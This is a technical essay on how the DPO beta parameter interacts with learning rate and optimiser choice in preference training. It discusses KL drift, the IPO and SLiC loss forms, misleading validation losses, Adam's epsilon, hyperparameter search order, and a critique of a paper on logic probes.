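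Changing the learning rate would also shift the peak. In the tolerance model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the beta at which KL peaks. If the peak appears only because training ended too early, the margin equation implies that halving the rate raises that beta by a factor of about 1.4. A sweep at a second learning rate could distinguish these explanations. Either way, the peak doesn't contradict the proof that KL can't fall as beta shrinks, because the proof applies to optimal policies and these runs stopped before reaching them.

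### The same question for IPO and SLiC

The August preprint covers only DPO runs, but the same reasoning applies to IPO and SLiC. SLiC's slope is β until the margin reaches 1/β, where it drops to zero. With a tolerance τ on the slope, a run with β above τ reaches a margin of 1/β and a run with β below τ doesn't move, so the curve would jump suddenly at τ instead of rising gradually to a peak.

For IPO, the effect of beta on the margin where training stalls depends on how the developer writes the loss. If the loss is (βρ − 1)², its slope has size 2β at the start, and training stalls at a margin of 1/β − τ/(2β²), which also peaks and then falls as beta shrinks. If the loss is (ρ − 1/(2β))², its starting slope has size 1/β, so a smaller beta gives larger steps. Training then stalls at a margin of 1/(2β) − τ/2, which rises steadily as beta shrinks.

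The two versions have the same minimum, apart from the factor of two in the target. But under SGD at a fixed learning rate, a small beta would slow down one version and speed up the other, perhaps until it became unstable. Anyone comparing IPO runs across papers would have to check the formula as well as the value of beta.

### Nearly equal losses, threefold KL

As in the Pythia runs, policies with equal DPO losses at different betas can drift by different amounts, and the August runs show how large the difference can be. The researcher trained policies in pairs, giving the one with the smaller beta a proportionally higher learning rate so that beta times learning rate was the same for both. The table gives the results after six epochs.

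| Data and model | Betas | Validation loss | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| Anthropic-HH, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.1 and 1.3 |

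The first row averages four seeds, and the others are single runs. UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs labelled by an AI model.

When two runs have equal ηβ, their margins grow at about the same speed at first. The run with the larger beta has the larger βρ, so its loss falls faster, but its slope also shrinks sooner. The other run's margin keeps growing and its βρ catches up, so the losses converge. If its beta is half as large, its margin is by then about twice as large, which near the reference would mean about four times the KL. On UltraFeedback with Qwen3-4B, the measured KL ratio stayed between 2.9 and 4.1 from the first checkpoint to the last.

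Catching up can take a long time. On Anthropic-HH, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 early on, and the two training losses still differed after six epochs. That policy at β = 0.005 had also drifted by 4 nats per token, so the reference would typically have given each token the policy wrote a probability more than 50 times lower. The text was very likely no longer good, though nobody scored it.

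The researcher did measure quality for the first pair in the table. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-14B, compared the policies' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. After correction for length, the win rate was 62.4% for the policy at β = 0.02 and 48.6% for the one at β = 0.01. The two policies could not be distinguished by their loss, but their win rates differed by about 14 percentage points.

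A second set of runs shows that this is more than noise. The researcher proposes dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant. This leaves the minimum unchanged and makes the slope start at one half for every beta. Under SGD, the new loss with a suitably lowered learning rate makes the same updates as the old one, apart from rounding. Runs with the new loss scored 63.4% and 49.4%, each within a percentage point of its counterpart.

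The policy that drifted further was worse, as we would expect past the peak of the curve of quality against KL. But two settings are too few to locate the peak, and they differed in learning rate as well as beta. The judge belongs to the same model family as the policy, so it may also favor answers that stay close to the original Qwen style. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, the policy that drifted further also scored lower, but only by about 2 points.

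Loss values can even put the runs in the wrong order. In another experiment on HelpSteer3, the researcher trained with the new loss at β = 0, 0.002 and 0.015 and evaluated the ordinary DPO loss on held-out pairs. The run at 0.015 learned the least but had the lowest loss. The run at β = 0, one of the two that learned the most, had a loss of exactly log 2, the same as an untrained policy, because βρ is zero whatever the margin. A developer who picks beta by the lowest validation loss would favour large betas for a reason unrelated to the answers.

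To get round this, the researcher evaluated all the runs with the same formula, which left out the reference model and set beta to 1 regardless of the value used in training. The result falls as the policy separates preferred responses more strongly from rejected ones, so it can be used to see which runs moved further. It doesn't measure quality either. In the main HelpSteer3 sweep, it was lowest at betas of 0.0025 and 0.003, where KL was highest.

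### What Adam does to the factor beta

Most language-model developers use Adam or a relative of it for this kind of training, and they rarely use plain SGD. Like Adafactor and RMSProp in the earlier sweeps, Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, notes that a factor c common to all the gradients therefore cancels. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), the size of an SGD update scales with the learning rate times the gradient, that of an Adam update with the learning rate alone, and that of an Adafactor update with the learning rate times the size of the parameters.

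For DPO, c is the beta in front of the slope, so runs that differ only in beta should start out alike, as expected for the Pythia sweep, and separate only when βρ approaches 1. This is an inference from the formulas, not a result reported in the August preprint. At βρ = 1, the slope for a pair has fallen to 54% of its starting value, which happens at a margin of 10 for β = 0.1 and 100 for β = 0.01. Until typical margins approach 10, runs at these two betas should have nearly the same KL and produce equally good answers.

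Adam also changes how beta restrains the policy later in training. If the slopes of all the pairs shrank by the same factor, Adam would gradually scale the updates back up and the policy would keep moving. The restraint therefore has to come from differences between pairs. Pairs with large margins lose weight relative to those the policy still ranks wrongly, and the gradients of the remaining pairs conflict and partly cancel, which shortens the steps.

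The normalisation helps explain why KL showed no hump in the earlier sweeps, and so does their range of betas, nearly all of which were 0.01 or higher. On HelpSteer3 with SGD, KL peaks at a beta below 0.01, so the August runs show no hump in that range either.

The cancellation fails when beta is extremely small. Adam adds a constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a gradient of βh, where h is the part that doesn't come from the factor in front, the step is proportional to

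m / (√v + ε/β),

where m is a running average of h and v is a running average of h². At β = 0.01 in the UltraFeedback runs, ε shortened a typical step by less than 0.01%, according to the gradient sizes that the researcher logged. It would halve the step at a beta of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of training, and at a still smaller beta later, once the gradients had grown.

The researcher tested such values with AdamW, a common version of Adam, in five runs per setting on UltraFeedback. At β = 10⁻³, the policy clearly learned. At 10⁻⁶, 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, the KL stayed close to zero for six epochs. The training loss also stayed near log 2, but this alone is only weak evidence that the policy barely moved, because even a margin of 100 would hardly change the loss at β = 10⁻⁶.

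The formula doesn't fully account for this result. It predicts that at β = 10⁻⁶ a typical step is still about 60% of its normal length, and that this percentage rises during training, so the policy should have moved. Steps are shorter for parameters with unusually small gradients, and rounding errors in such small numbers may have contributed, but neither explanation can be confirmed from the logged averages. No one would choose a beta of 10⁻⁶ in practice, so the discrepancy matters little for ordinary training.

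There is no set of AdamW runs across the usual range with the KL measured at every beta. In the HelpSteer3 runs with the rewritten loss, which also used Adam, β = 0.002 moved the policy more than β = 0.015. SGD gives the same order, so we can't conclude from this that Adam removes the hump. The preprint also covers only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters trained with LoRA, and training all the parameters might produce different gradient sizes.

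### Choosing beta and the learning rate together

Published settings fit the idea that beta hardly affects Adam's step size. *TGDPO* (2025) lists the DPO settings a grid search selected for five combinations of model and data, all trained with AdamW. Beta was 0.01 in two and 0.1 in three, while the learning rate was always between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁷. Under SGD, a tenfold smaller beta would have needed about ten times the learning rate to start at the same speed. The August SGD experiments used learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, at least a hundred times those in *TGDPO*.

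*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends a beta between 0.05 and 0.5. It warns, without mentioning the optimiser, that too small a beta makes the gradient vanish, so that the model may move far but barely learns which direction to move in. The warning is right for SGD at a fixed learning rate. With Adam, training starts as fast with a beta of 0.01 as with one of 0.5, and the danger is instead that the policy drifts too far.

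The order of a search can also affect which beta looks best. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search that first compared learning rates at β = 0.2 and then compared betas at the best rate. The best beta was 0.2, the value for which the learning rate had already been tuned. The differences were modest, and 0.2 may well have been a good choice for the paraphrase-recognition task, but the search did not test smaller betas with learning rates tuned for them.

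Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on UltraFeedback. For each beta, they generally tried four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, kept the best one, and plotted the length-corrected win rate against KL. For DPO and IPO on Llama models, they skipped the lowest rate because results had steadily worsened as the rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Tuning the learning rate separately for each beta makes the comparison of quality fair. But the KL of each point then depends on both beta and the learning rate, so such a curve is less suited to measuring how much drift a given beta causes.

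The interaction also makes it harder to interpret a drop in quality at the smallest betas. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that two 7-billion-parameter models scored better on AlpacaEval 2 as beta shrank, until the constraint became too weak and scores fell. Too much drift is the natural explanation, but with SGD the same drop could come from a policy that had hardly moved. Only measuring KL or the margins would distinguish the two.

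Small betas also seem to make results less predictable. In the tuning runs of *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), lower betas gave DPO higher scores, but the scores varied more, and β = 0.05 offered the best balance. The reason may be that the loss restrains the policy less at a small beta, so the learning rate and the length of training have more influence on where a run ends.

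### Logic probes and a change of beta halfway

Some papers, such as *SP^2DPO* (2026), describe larger betas as enforcing stronger updates and smaller betas as keeping the policy closer to the reference. This is correct for the KL in SGD runs with beta below the value where KL peaks, but with the standard loss and Adam at ordinary betas, larger betas keep the policy closer to the reference.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reads beta in the same reversed way and calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure". He trained three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, with AdamW and LoRA at 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step. He tested the models on 14 fixed questions about logic, arithmetic, output format, resistance to false claims and negation. A positive score on a question means the model gave the correct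 answer a higher log-probability per token than a wrong one.

Mistral-7B's average score on the three logic questions was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at most other betas. Scores between β = 0.008 and β = 0.02 ranged from −0.06 to +0.16, but chance could produce differences of that size, since the standard deviation across five seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13. The low scores at both ends of the sweep stand out more clearly. They were between −0.33 and −0.65 for betas up to 0.004 and about −0.4 for betas of 0.05 and above. The model therefore probably did best on logic at intermediate betas. Pollanen describes a narrow pocket with sharp boundaries, comparable to a phase transition, but the scores fit a smoother change better, and three questions with mostly single runs are too little data to establish sharp boundaries.

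LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate by a factor of 20 at three of the betas. Qwen-1.5-7B changed gradually. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, was highest at β = 0.02. Pollanen takes this as a sign that benchmark scores can improve while reasoning gets worse, and writes that the logic score was strongly negative at that beta. The example is weak, because the logic score in his table is −0.02, close to its best values.

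Pollanen reports no KL, so we have to use other evidence to infer how far each policy drifted. In Mistral-7B, the preference margin at the end of training rose from 1.4 at β = 0.0005 to 8.3 at β = 0.1, with a dip in between. If this margin includes the factor β, as margins in DPO training logs often do, ρ fell from 2,800 to 83, and the smallest beta moved the policy furthest by far. If it doesn't, ρ rose with beta. Pollanen doesn't define the margin precisely enough to tell which is right, although he calls it the optimised proxy, which for DPO would be βρ.

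The same ambiguity affects his warning that the margin can be a poor measure of ability. Across the 13 betas, LLaMA-2-7B's logic score correlated at −0.91 with the preference margin. If the margin is βρ, it is no more comparable across betas than the loss is, and the strong correlation may show only that both changed with beta. His advice not to choose beta by the margin would still be sound.

The paper's most original experiment tests whether a policy's history matters. Mistral-7B followed two training paths: 200 steps at β = 0.01, or 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then another 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 on the first path and −0.12 on the second, and the average format score was −0.76 on the first and −1.02 on the second. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032 for logic and 0.021 for format. A rank test for logic gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five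 pairs.

Pollanen concludes that training at a high beta does damage that a later reduction doesn't repair. But the second path also had twice as many steps. He presents the extra training as something that should have helped, but in the Pythia and Llama runs quality often fell as training continued at a constant beta, so the additional steps alone could have lowered the scores. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 throughout, which he didn't include, would separate the two explanations. A KL estimate at the end of each path would show whether the second policy had drifted further.
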